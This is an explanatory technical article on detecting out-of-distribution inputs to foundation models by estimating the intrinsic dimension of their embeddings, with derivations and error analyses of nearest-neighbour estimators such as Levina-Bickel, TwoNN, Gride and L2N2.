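# Intrinsic dimension as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs to foundation models

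## What an intrinsic-dimension alarm measures

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of data points varies locally. It is often far smaller than the number of measurements describing each point. Statisticians estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. Machine-learning researchers have proposed treating an unusual estimate for new inputs as a warning that the model may handle them badly.

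*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "foundation models" for large neural networks that developers pre-train on massive, varied datasets and then adapt to many tasks. They include language models such as Llama and vision-language models such as CLIP, which represents images and text together. At each layer, the network turns an input, or each part of an input, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The three language models examined in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) use 4,096 numbers per embedding, so each embedding is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a collection of embeddings forms a cloud of points. An intrinsic-dimension alarm responds to the local shape of this cloud.

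### Few directions in a long vector

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) works through a simple example with 64 frontal photographs of one person, taken as a lamp moves around the head. Each picture is shrunk to 32 by 28 pixels, so 896 numbers describe it. The pictures differ a great deal, because a lamp at the side throws much of the face into shadow, but two angles, the lamp's elevation and bearing, determine all the variation. The pictures therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface that curves through 896-dimensional space.

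A manifold is a space that looks flat at close range. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that natural images, text and similar data lie on or near low-dimensional manifolds. Many researchers think it partly explains the success of deep learning, though Schulte and Rügamer note that its validity is still debated.

To see what "dimension" means at a single point, draw a small ball around the point and double its radius. If the data lie along a line, the ball now holds about twice as much of the data; on a surface it holds four times as much, and in d dimensions 2 to the power d times as much. The pointwise dimension is this growth rate in the limit of tiny balls:

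d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r goes to 0,

where μ(B(x, r)) is the share of the probability that falls within distance r of x.

*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the low-dimensional set behind a real dataset may not be a smooth sheet, or even have the same dimension everywhere. Schulte and Rügamer cite 2023 work by Brown and colleagues, who found that the estimated dimension differs between classes in several image datasets, which fits a set of separate surfaces better than a single one. An alarm could therefore go off merely because today's inputs contain more cat images than yesterday's.

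*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension. A curve can always be drawn through every point, so the 64 photographs would fit a one-dimensional description as well as a two-dimensional one. Only the support of the distribution (roughly, the full set of inputs that the source could produce) has a dimension. We can call the face example two-dimensional because we know about the lamp, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a large model's embeddings.

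### Out of distribution, relative to what?

In the classical setting, a model learns from one distribution of inputs and later receives inputs from another, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Detecting them lets a person or a fallback system step in before the model gives a confident wrong answer.

Outsiders can rarely consult a foundation model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosures. The average was about 40 points out of 100, and training data was among the topics on which the companies revealed least. A foundation model also has more than one training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) defines OOD separately for pretraining, instruction tuning and each later stage. In its example, a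 coding instruction in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining data but unlike the instruction-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the likely problem is in following the instruction, since the model has the knowledge.

Whoever builds an alarm has to choose a reference set, the stored embeddings of inputs that count as normal for the task. These inputs might be last month's customer queries or a benchmark's clean images. If they are all holiday photos, a chest X-ray will look abnormal even if the model was trained on a million X-rays. A worse error is the reverse, where an input raises no alarm because it resembles the reference set, even though the model never learned to handle it.

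### Content, style and sabotage

Researchers usually separate changes of content from changes of appearance. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Under semantic shift, the new inputs belong to categories absent from training, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given an image of a zebra. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the relation between image and label stays the same, as when a dog is drawn in pencil or photographed with a cheaper camera. A hospital causes a covariate shift when it starts using a new scanner.

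Whether an alarm should respond to covariate shift depends on its purpose. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors reserve "OOD" for new classes, while others include changes of style or domain. Full-spectrum detection, which *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on, counts familiar content in a new style as normal. An alarm on the pencil sketch is a false alarm in that setting but a correct detection under the wider definition, so a detector's score on the same images can differ considerably depending on the definition used.

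Lin and colleagues go further and argue that new categories are the wrong test for vision-language models, because these models learn from open-ended captions and no list of their training categories exists. They propose asking instead how well the model learned a concept, and count an object as OOD if it is peripheral to its scene or appears in an unusual form. This seems closer to what a user cares about. But they pick out such objects using models that score how well images match texts, which would presumably favor detectors built on the same kind of score.

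An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. Its content and style may look unchanged to a human. Unlike the effects of a new camera, the alteration comes from a search for the small change that moves the embedding most usefully for the attacker. An attacker who knows about the alarm can also search for changes that don't set it off.

No alarm that works from the input alone can detect some shifts. Yang and colleagues mention a model trained before 2023 that still answers Paris Saint-Germain when asked for Lionel Messi's team. The correct answer has changed, but the question is the same, so its embedding is too.

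### Three clouds of points

"The intrinsic dimension of the embeddings" can refer to three different clouds, and each supports a different alarm.

Most studies of network geometry use a dataset-level cloud, with one point per input. For example, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from a collection of Wikipedia text through each language model and kept the embedding of the last token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. This gives one number for the whole collection. A shift in that number could reveal that a stream of inputs has drifted, for example because a camera lens has fogged or a new group of users has arrived. The number cannot be used to identify which input is odd, and one strange prompt among thousands would barely change it.

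A detector can judge inputs one at a time by estimating the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each new embedding, relative to a set of stored ones. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models. It draws a random batch of clean embeddings and computes the estimate from the new point's distances to its nearest neighbours in the batch. If the new point lies well away from the surface on which normal data sit, a small enough ball around it contains no normal data, and the limit that defines pointwise dimension has no finite value. The estimator still returns a number because it uses neighbours at a finite distance. For the inputs the alarm is meant to catch, that number is therefore not a dimension, though it may still be a good score for detecting them.

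The last cloud consists of the embeddings from a single input. A 300-token prompt yields 300 embeddings at each layer, and an image yields one for each small square patch that a vision model cuts it into. The dimension of this cloud reflects how the parts of the input differ from one another. A change in dimension might reveal scrambled or oddly repetitive text, and perhaps some harmful prompts. Computing the estimate requires no reference set, but deciding which values are unusual does. The estimate has a weaker statistical justification here, because Binnie and colleagues define an estimator for points drawn independently from one distribution, while in a typical language model each token's embedding depends on all the tokens before it. A short prompt also provides very few points.

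Findings about one cloud may not hold for another. Schulte and Rügamer found that the last-token embeddings of different prompts have an average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors' directions match) near 0.2 through most layers of Llama. They also discuss a 2025 result by Viswanathan and colleagues, who compared tokens of the same prompt in Llama and found that the similarity rose with depth.

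### Grading the alarm, and its competition

Each of these alarms produces a score, and a common measure of how well the score works is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but abnormal inputs tend to score lower than normal ones. This can happen with intrinsic dimension, which can fall as well as rise on abnormal inputs, so the designer has to decide in advance which direction counts as suspicious.

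FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the alarm flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. At an FPR95 of 0.2, the alarm wrongly flags 200 of every 1,000 normal inputs. Some papers instead use the name for the share of abnormal inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs through. FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Some alternatives to dimension take less computation and are better known. One is the k-NN distance, which in the version that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use is the mean distance from an input's embedding to its k nearest reference embeddings. The LID estimate starts from the same distances but depends only on their ratios. Multiplying every distance by ten makes the k-NN distance ten times larger but leaves the LID estimate unchanged. Adding ten to every distance raises both, because the ratios move towards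 one. If a shift mostly adds a similar amount to every distance, it is unclear what the dimension estimate adds to the plain distance.

The Mahalanobis distance compares the input with the reference cloud as a whole:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the new embedding, μ the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. For a cigar-shaped cloud, a step out through the side counts for more than an equal step along the length.

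Maximum concept matching uses a model such as CLIP and needs no reference images. CLIP's training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. The user writes a short text prompt for each normal concept, such as "a photo of a dog". The detector measures the similarity between the image's embedding and each prompt's, rescales the similarities to sum to one, and keeps the largest. A low maximum means that no normal concept fits clearly better than the others. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes the general approach of comparing images with prompts for normal concepts.

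None of these scores is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 20 scores across several image classifiers and found that the best family of scores depends more on the learned embeddings than on the design of the score. The paper gives the example of the Mahalanobis distance, which did well on small image datasets, looked unstable on the much larger ImageNet, and largely recovered once later researchers normalised the embeddings. A claim that a dimension score outperforms a distance score therefore means little unless both were computed from the same embeddings, prepared in the same way.

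### A correct number and a useful one

Papers often blur whether an intrinsic-dimension estimate is correct with whether it separates normal inputs from abnormal ones, but neither implies the other. Schulte and Rügamer firmly conclude that the common estimators do not give correct dimensions for neural embeddings. Yet they also find that the estimates follow similar patterns across independently trained models, which suggests that the estimates reflect something real about the geometry.

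Estimates of intrinsic dimension can rise sharply as the light fades, even when the scene stays the same. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) filmed scale models of landscapes and towns under a daylight reference and five standard night levels, from a full moon to a moonless, overcast sky. A motorised rig kept the frames aligned, so the content was identical at every level. On raw pixels in daylight, one common estimator gave a dimension of about 3.1 and another about 2.2. Both estimates stayed about the same under the full moon. At darker levels they rose to about 7, then to 20, and reached between 31 and 36 at the darkest.

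The increase came from sensor noise, not from anything new in the scenes. The noise adds random directions at the fine scale where nearest-neighbour estimators work. The estimate of 31 is plainly wrong as a measure of the scenes' own variety. It is probably wrong for the noisy frames too, because their true dimension is the number of pixels if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. But the high estimate is still a clear sign that the camera is no longer capturing the scenes properly. This sign was somewhat weaker in the embeddings of a small image network, ResNet-18, where the estimate at the darkest level was about 25, because the network filters out part of the noise. Rueff and colleagues compared whole sets of frames, so their figures support an alarm on a batch. They did not test whether a single dark frame would stand out against a daylight reference set.

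## How nearest-neighbour estimators compute a dimension

Nearest-neighbour estimators rely on a simple fact of geometry: in d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d. If the data have roughly constant density f(x) near a point x, the share of all N points that fall within distance r of x is about

n/N ≈ f(x) · V_d · r^d,

where n is the number of points in the ball and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Nobody knows the density, but comparing two balls around the same point cancels it. If a ball of radius r₁ holds n₁ points and a ball of radius r₂ holds n₂, then

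d ≈ log(n₂/n₁) / log(r₂/r₁).

Suppose the 10th neighbour of x lies at distance 1 and the 20th at distance 1.07. The estimated dimension is log 2 / log 1.07, or about 10. If the 20th neighbour were at 1.41 instead, the estimate would be about 2. The estimators below differ in which neighbours they use and how they combine the distance ratios.

### Pointwise dimension and LID

The pointwise dimension is the limit of log μ(B(x, r)) / log r as the ball shrinks to nothing. Michael Houle's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) starts from the same probabilities but also has a value at each finite distance. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2015), set it out as follows. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point falls within distance r of x. Then the LID at distance r is

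LID(r) = lim [log F((1 + ε)r) − log F(r)] / log(1 + ε), as ε goes to 0,

which equals r · F′(r) / F(r) wherever F is positive and has a derivative F′. In words, it is the percentage increase in neighbours for each 1% increase in radius. Where the LID is 10, a radius 1% longer takes in about 10% more points. Houle showed that this also measures how poorly distance discriminates between points, since a high LID means that many points lie at nearly the same distance.

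The two definitions are closely related because F(r) is μ(B(x, r)). LID(r) is the slope of log F plotted against log r, while the pointwise dimension is the limit of log F divided by log r as r goes to 0. By L'Hôpital's rule, if the slope has a limit, the ratio has the same one. When people speak of the LID at a point without giving a distance, they mean the limit of the slope, so it equals the pointwise dimension whenever that limit exists.

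At a finite distance the slope and the ratio can differ a lot. For example, F(r) = 100 · r⁵ describes a perfectly five-dimensional neighbourhood. At r = 0.01 the slope is 5, but log F / log r is only 4, because the constant 100 still affects the ratio at that distance. Estimators have only finite distances, so they measure the slope.

The finite-distance version also helps to explain the estimate for an input that lies off the surface where the normal data sit. Imagine a point at height h above a flat plane that the data fill evenly. A ball of radius r around the point cuts the plane in a disc of area π(r² − h²), so

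LID(r) = 2r² / (r² − h²).

At r = 1.1h this is about 11.5, and at r = 2h it is about 2.7. The first value is high because there are no neighbours up to distance h and many just beyond it, not because anything in this picture has 11 dimensions. The designer of an alarm may want such a high value, but the score depends on how far the neighbourhood reaches compared with h.

### The Levina-Bickel estimate

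Schulte and Rügamer name two estimators as the most common in work on neural embeddings. The older is the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) derives it from a model of how points scatter.

Let T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ T_k be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours. Under the model, the data in the small ball of radius T_k around x follow a homogeneous Poisson process, meaning that points land independently and with the same average density everywhere. Given T_k, the other k − 1 neighbours lie uniformly at random inside the ball. Each has a chance of (t/T_k)^d of lying within distance t of x, because that is the smaller ball's share of the volume. So for a neighbour at distance T, the chance that log(T_k/T) exceeds s is e^(−ds).

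This is the exponential distribution with rate d, whose mean is 1/d. A high dimension therefore means small log ratios, with most neighbours crowded near the edge of the ball. The log-likelihood of d, given the k − 1 observed ratios, is

(k − 1) log d − d · Σ log(T_k/T_j) + constant,

where the sum runs over j = 1, …, k − 1. Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹.

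The dimension estimate is the inverse of the average log ratio. At one step in the original derivation, Levina and Bickel mistakenly divide the log ratios by the dimension instead of multiplying them by it. Das Gupta and Huang (2012) give that step correctly in *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*.

Suppose the five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. The log ratios of the largest distance to the other four are 0.223, 0.128, 0.073 and 0.030. Their average is 0.1135, and the estimate is its reciprocal, 8.8. Adding 1 to all five distances raises the estimate to about 18.

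Amsaleg and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They treat the nearest distances as extreme values, the smallest in a large sample, and use a general result that such values approximately follow a power law. The MLE is then the Hill estimator, a well-known way to estimate the exponent of a power-law tail. This argument makes weaker assumptions than the Poisson model, but it holds only in the limit of very small distances. With a few thousand stored embeddings, the neighbours may be too far away for the approximation to be accurate.

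### Bias and scatter at a single point

On average, the formula overestimates the dimension. The mean log ratio is an unbiased estimate of 1/d, but inverting it biases the result upward, because a mean that is too low raises the estimate more than a mean that is too high by the same amount lowers it. The expected value of d̂ is d · (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 5.6% too high at k = 20 and double the true value at k = 3. Levina and Bickel point out that using k − 2 in place of k − 1 removes this bias. In the worked example, where k is 5, this lowers the estimate from 8.8 to 6.6.

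If a detector always uses the same k, changing the convention multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect detection. The difference matters when comparing dimensions from papers that used different conventions and small neighbourhoods.

The scatter is a bigger problem. With the k − 2 form, the variance is d²/(k − 3), so the standard deviation is

d / √(k − 3).

At k = 20 the scatter is about 24% of d. If the true dimension is 10 everywhere, estimates at individual points typically miss by 2.4, and if it is 50 they typically miss by 12. Normal inputs alone produce this scatter, which limits how tight a threshold can be. Reducing it to 10% requires 103 neighbours, and the farthest of these may be so far away that the density is not constant or the surface is not flat.

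Levina and Bickel studied this trade-off in simulations. For points from a five-dimensional Gaussian, the estimates were far too high at the smallest values of k, came close to 5 by about k = 10, and gradually fell below 5 as k grew. The best range of k varied with the dimension and the sample size. They chose to average the estimates for k = 10 to 20, mostly for simplicity.

### Averaging over many points

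Levina and Bickel estimated the dimension of a whole cloud by taking the arithmetic mean of the estimates at all its points. In a 2005 comment, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani advised averaging the inverses, 1/d̂, and inverting the result. This gives the harmonic mean of the estimates, and Binnie and colleagues note that it helps considerably when k is small.

The reason is that each inverse is an average of log ratios, so averaging the inverses over N points pools N(k − 1) exponential values with the same rate. The maximum-likelihood estimate for the pooled sample requires only one inversion. The ordinary mean inverts at every point before averaging, so with the k − 1 form it keeps the full bias however many points there are. At k = 3, even a million points would give about 2d.

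Das Gupta and Huang object that pooling treats the neighbourhoods as independent when they are not, because nearby points share neighbours. But the average log ratio has the right expected value whether or not the neighbourhoods overlap, so the overlap mainly affects the error bars, and that effect seems modest. Levina and Bickel argue that N points contain roughly N/k independent groups, so the variance still shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In their Gaussian simulations of the ordinary mean, the standard deviation calculated as if all points were independent was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the actual one.

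A batch alarm that averages inverse dimensions, and so uses the harmonic mean, will tend to miss a few high-dimensional inputs and react strongly to a few low-dimensional ones. If all 100 inputs in a batch have a local dimension of 10, the ordinary and harmonic means are both 10. If ten of those inputs have dimension 100 instead, the ordinary mean rises to 19, but the harmonic mean rises only to 11. If the ten have dimension 1, the ordinary mean falls only to 9.1, while the harmonic mean falls to 5.3.

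### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use the smallest possible neighbourhood. Their estimator, TwoNN, needs only the ratio of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours, m = T₂/T₁, so the density has to be constant only out to the second neighbour.

The distribution of m follows from the volume argument above with k = 2. Given the second neighbour's distance, the first lies within T₂/m of the centre with probability m^(−d). The ratio therefore exceeds m with that probability, and its cumulative distribution is the Pareto law

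F(m) = 1 − m^(−d), for m ≥ 1.

Facco and colleagues derive it a little differently, from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. These volumes are independent exponential variables, and the unknown density cancels in the ratio of two shells. Rearranging the law and taking logs gives a straight line through the origin with slope d:

−log(1 − F(m)) = d · log m.

The estimator computes m for every point, sorts the N values, and gives the i-th smallest the empirical value F = i/N. It then plots −log(1 − F) against log m and fits a line through the origin. The largest ratio must be excluded because it has F = 1, which makes −log(1 − F) infinite. Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of ratios because a few very large ones can tilt the line.

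The effect of discarding the largest 10% of the ratios depends on the data. With 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 with or without them. For a 14-dimensional cube, it was 14.09 with all the ratios and 13.91 after trimming. But for a 20-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails, it was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 after trimming.

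One standard dataset contains images of an artificial face in which only the lighting and two pose angles vary. TwoNN estimated its dimension at about 3.5, and Levina and Bickel's estimator gave 4.3. Levina and Bickel defend a value near 4 by arguing that flat pictures of a turning head need more than one basis image. This argument is unconvincing, because three smoothly varying quantities produce a set of images with at most three dimensions, however curved the set is.

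The line fit has a maximum-likelihood counterpart, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, write as

d̂ = (N − 1) / Σ log mᵢ.

Its variance is d²/(N − 2) if the ratios are independent, so the standard error is about d/√N. With 10,000 embeddings that is 1% of d, and with 100 it is 10%. Schulte and Rügamer show that both the Levina-Bickel estimator and TwoNN converge to the pointwise dimension as the sample grows, if the data fill a smooth manifold with a continuous density. For the Levina-Bickel estimate at a single point, k must grow too, though more slowly than N.

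### Why one ratio tells us almost nothing

TwoNN's accuracy comes entirely from the number of points. In *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited*, Benkő, Stippinger and colleagues (2020) worked out the exact distribution of the estimate log 2 / log m, which uses a single ratio m. The median is the true dimension d, but the distribution is extremely wide and its mean is infinite. The probability that the estimate falls below t is 2^(−d/t), so if the true dimension is 10, a quarter of the estimates fall below 5, a quarter fall above 24, and the middle 90% run from 2.3 to 135.

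The ratio would be nearly useless for flagging a single input. Suppose that normal inputs have dimension 10 and abnormal ones dimension 20, and that the Pareto law holds exactly for both. A score based on a single ratio then has an AUC of only 2/3. TwoNN is reasonable for testing whether a batch of inputs has changed, but flagging a single input requires more neighbours, so the Levina-Bickel form is the natural choice for that task.

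### Distance differences of one per cent

Setting F(m) to one half in the Pareto law gives the median ratio:

m = 2^(1/d).

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the same relation in reverse, as a shortcut for TwoNN that estimates the dimension as log 2 divided by the log of the median ratio. It also shows that the median ratio differs little between high dimensions. At d = 5 the ratio is 1.149, so the second neighbour is typically about 15% farther away than the first. At d = 50 the ratio is 1.014, and at d = 100 it is 1.007.

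High estimates therefore rest on distance differences of about 1%. A small disturbance that adds 0.001 to the median ratio lowers an estimate of 5 to 4.97, but an estimate of 100 to 87. An estimate can rise from 50 to 100 because the second-nearest neighbour is typically 0.7% farther away than the nearest, rather than 1.4%. Such a change may still be consistent enough across a large batch to detect out-of-distribution inputs well, but it doesn't mean the data has gained fifty new directions.

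### Gride, moments, TLE and L2N2

Several later estimators change the neighbours or the averaging. Gride, which Denti and colleagues introduced, replaces the first and second neighbours with the n₁-th and n₂-th. Under the same Poisson model, the ratio m of their distances has density

p(m) = d · (m^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [ m^((n₂−1)d+1) · B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) ],

where B is the Beta function. In general no closed formula gives the best d, so a computer finds the maximum of the likelihood numerically. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, Gride reduces to TwoNN.

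A common choice is n₂ = 2n₁, which leaves n₁ as a scale parameter. Schulte and Rügamer averaged estimates at six scales, from the 2nd and 1st neighbours up to the 64th and 32nd. Larger values of n₁ reduce the effect of fine-grained noise, which can inflate the estimate. When Denti and colleagues tested TwoNN on 5,000 points from a noisy spiral, it gave 2.99, although the curve is one-dimensional. However, larger values also require the density to stay constant over a greater distance, out to the n₂-th neighbour.

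Facco and colleagues change the scale in another way, by thinning out the data so that the nearest neighbours are farther apart. They took 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2, while larger samples gave higher values because the neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the estimate. The size of a reference set is therefore also a scale parameter, and storing more normal examples can change the dimension estimated for the same input.

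The method of moments avoids logarithms. In a d-dimensional ball of radius w, the average distance from the centre is w · d/(d + 1). If a is the average neighbour distance divided by w, solving for the dimension gives

d̂ = a / (1 − a).

For the five distances in the earlier example, where the outermost is w = 1, a is 0.895 and the estimate is 8.5, close to the MLE's 8.8. Amsaleg and colleagues also derive versions that use the average squared or cubed distance, but the variance rises with the power. They recommend low powers, for which the variance is only slightly above the MLE's.

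To get more information from a small neighbourhood, TLE uses the distances between neighbours as well as their distances to the centre. Twenty neighbours form 190 pairs. But a neighbour near the edge of the ball has some of its own neighbours outside the ball. Including them would widen the neighbourhood, and ignoring them would bias the result. Binnie and colleagues explain that TLE uses only the original neighbours and adjusts the distances to compensate. It repeats the estimate from each neighbour's position and from that position's reflection through the centre, then takes the harmonic mean of the estimates.

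This assumes that the LID varies smoothly from a point to its neighbours. That is doubtful for an abnormal input, because its neighbours are normal and the distances among them describe the normal data. Those distances would presumably weaken the signal used for detection.

L2N2, the newest of these estimators, comes from *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026). It averages −log(log m) over all points. Since log m is exponential with rate d, this average tends to log d plus Euler's constant, about 0.577. Subtracting the constant and exponentiating recovers d. Ong and colleagues prove that this works for any smooth manifold and any density with finite, positive upper and lower bounds.

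The average is too low in small samples, so Ong and colleagues calibrate it on Gaussian data of known dimension. For 1,000 points, they fit the average as 0.911 · log d + 0.703. Without this calibration, the formula would give about 17 for a true dimension of 20. On 24 artificial manifolds with 2,500 points each, L2N2's average error was 10.0%, compared with 11.0% for TwoNN and Gride, 16.0% for the MLE and 20.6% for TLE.

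The one-point lead over TwoNN is small, and it may come more from the calibration than from the double logarithm. In ideal conditions the double logarithm is noisier, with a standard error of about 1.28 · d/√N compared with TwoNN's d/√N. Ong and colleagues suggest that it helps because the MLE's inverse becomes very large when a ratio is close to 1. This is a problem when averaging the estimates themselves, but averaging their inverses avoids it. The calibration also requires a guess at the range of likely dimensions. Ong and colleagues used 1 to 20 for the artificial manifolds and 10 to 40 for most real datasets, and the fitted constants differ between the two ranges.

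### Shared assumptions

All of these estimators assume that the density is constant and the surface nearly flat across the neighbourhood. The derivations depend on a smaller ball of radius t containing a share (t/T_k)^d of the neighbourhood's points, which is no longer true if either assumption fails. The neighbourhood must also not reach the surface's edges. TwoNN needs these conditions to hold only out to the second neighbour, while an MLE with k = 20 needs them to hold out to the twentieth. Binnie and colleagues would therefore expect the bias to grow with k, but in their tests it did not always grow.

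The points must also be independent draws from one distribution, which near-duplicates easily violate. If a reference set contains two almost identical images, the first neighbour of each is extremely close, so the ratio m is very large and the estimated dimension at both points drops towards zero. Consecutive video frames or repeated customer queries could have this effect even when nothing is wrong with the inputs.

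Finally, the points must lie exactly on the surface, without noise. Real embeddings never fully satisfy this. Noise much smaller than the distance between neighbours has little effect, but if the noise is about as large as that distance, the estimate also counts the directions in which the noise moves points off the surface.

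## Where the estimators give wrong dimensions

The nearest-neighbour formulas are exact when independent points fill a flat region evenly, but embeddings don't meet these conditions. Too few points usually make the estimate too low, and noise makes it too high. Curvature and uneven density can bias it in either direction. These errors can cancel, so a plausible estimate is only weak evidence that the conditions hold.

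### Too few points

Nearest-neighbour estimators assume that a point's neighbours are close to it, which requires a great many points in high dimensions. Only a fraction 2^(−d) of a d-dimensional ball's volume lies within half a radius of its centre. For the central point to average one neighbour that close, the ball must contain about 1,000 points in 10 dimensions and about 10^15 in 50.

Schulte and Rügamer tested the effect by drawing 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension. The MLE with k = 20 and TwoNN both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Changing k did not remove the underestimation.

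A rough calculation shows how large the shortfall becomes. In a high-dimensional ball nearly all the points lie close to the surface, in directions almost perpendicular to one another, so most pairs are about 1.41 radii apart. In 1,000 dimensions, the nearest of 5,000 points is only about 6% closer than a typical one. From the rate at which neighbours accumulate at that distance, TwoNN should return roughly

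d̂ ≈ 7.5 · (√d − 3.5)

for 5,000 points and true dimensions of 100 or more. This is about 50 for a true dimension of 100, 210 for 1,000 and 450 for 4,096. The estimate still rises with the true dimension, but only about as fast as its square root.

Having more coordinates does not by itself make the estimates wrong. When Schulte and Rügamer kept the true dimension at 50 and placed the ball in increasingly large spaces, the estimates barely changed. This is expected, because adding empty axes doesn't change the distances between points.

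Estimates improve slowly with more data. Binnie and colleagues ran the Levina-Bickel estimator on standard test shapes at four sample sizes, 20 times each. The table shows the average estimate at whichever setting came closest to the true dimension. Nobody can choose the setting this way with real data, because the true dimension is unknown.

| Shape | True dimension | 625 points | 1,250 points | 2,500 points | 5,000 points |
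|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Cube | 24 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Cube | 70 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 43.2 |

For the 70-dimensional cube, the last doubling of the data raised the estimate by 1.6. Even if every later doubling raised it as much, the estimate would need 17 more doublings to reach 70, which means over 600 million points.

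Small samples also give more erratic estimates than the usual formulas predict. If the variance were inversely proportional to the number of points, it would be eight times as large with 625 points as with 5,000. On a 10-dimensional sphere, Binnie and colleagues found that the median of this ratio across their estimators was 15.3. The standard deviation at 625 points was therefore nearly 40% larger than predicted from the value at 5,000, and an alarm threshold based on that prediction would be too tight for small batches.

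### Edges

An estimate is too low when its neighbourhood reaches past the edge of the data, because there are no neighbours beyond the edge. For a point on a line segment at distance h from one end, the neighbourhood gains points on both sides until its radius reaches h, and on one side only after that. The finite-distance LID is 1 up to h, drops suddenly to 1/2, and then climbs back towards 1 as the radius grows.

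In high dimensions, this affects almost every point in a ball or a cube. The part of a ball within 0.9 radii of its centre holds 35% of the volume in 10 dimensions but only 0.5% in 50.

Binnie and colleagues think that edges and small samples are the main causes of underestimation, but they warn against expecting underestimation everywhere, because the share of points near an edge doesn't have to grow with the dimension. In their example, a cylinder made from a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere and the interval from −1 to 1, the share of the volume within δ of the edge is δ for every d. Nobody knows whether the embeddings of a large model are more like the cube or the cylinder, so there is no general factor by which to raise the estimates.

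### Noise

Noise causes the opposite error, which can be much larger in relative terms. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, planned to estimate the dimension of a small network's internal representations and first tested the estimators on spheres of known dimension. Each test used 500 points in a space with 32 axes, with added noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN gave 18.7 for a circle, which has dimension 1. For true dimensions from 1 to 8, its estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high.

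Adly blames the small sample, the curvature and the large number of axes. The noise is a better explanation. On a circle of radius 1, 500 evenly spread points lie about 0.013 apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on every axis, it separates two points by about

0.05 · √(2 · 32) = 0.4.

About 60 other points on the circle lie within that distance. The noise, which varies in 32 directions, almost entirely determines which of them ends up nearest. Adly does not specify whether the 0.05 applies to each axis or to the whole displacement, but it makes little difference, because even a whole displacement of 0.05 would separate points by about 0.07, more than five times their spacing.

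Other explanations fit less well than noise. Binnie and colleagues obtained an estimate of 1.0 for a noiseless one-dimensional helix with 625 points, so a small sample and a moderate bend are not enough to produce an estimate of 18.7. Extra axes matter only because they give the noise more directions. With 4,096 axes, noise of 0.05 on each would separate points by about 4.5, more than twice the width of the circle. Noise also fits the smaller errors at higher dimensions. On an 8-dimensional sphere of the same radius, 500 points are typically about 0.6 from their nearest neighbours, so noise of 0.4 has less influence over which points are nearest.

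More data would make this error worse, as it did on Facco and colleagues' noisy plane. With enough points, TwoNN's estimate would approach 32, the dimension of the region that the noise fills.

The number of spare directions also matters when the noise is slight. Binnie and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 2,500 points on two spheres in 11-dimensional space. Several estimators did well on the 10-dimensional sphere, which has one spare direction, but gave much too high a dimension for the 6-dimensional sphere, which has five. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 significantly changed the results of some of these estimators.

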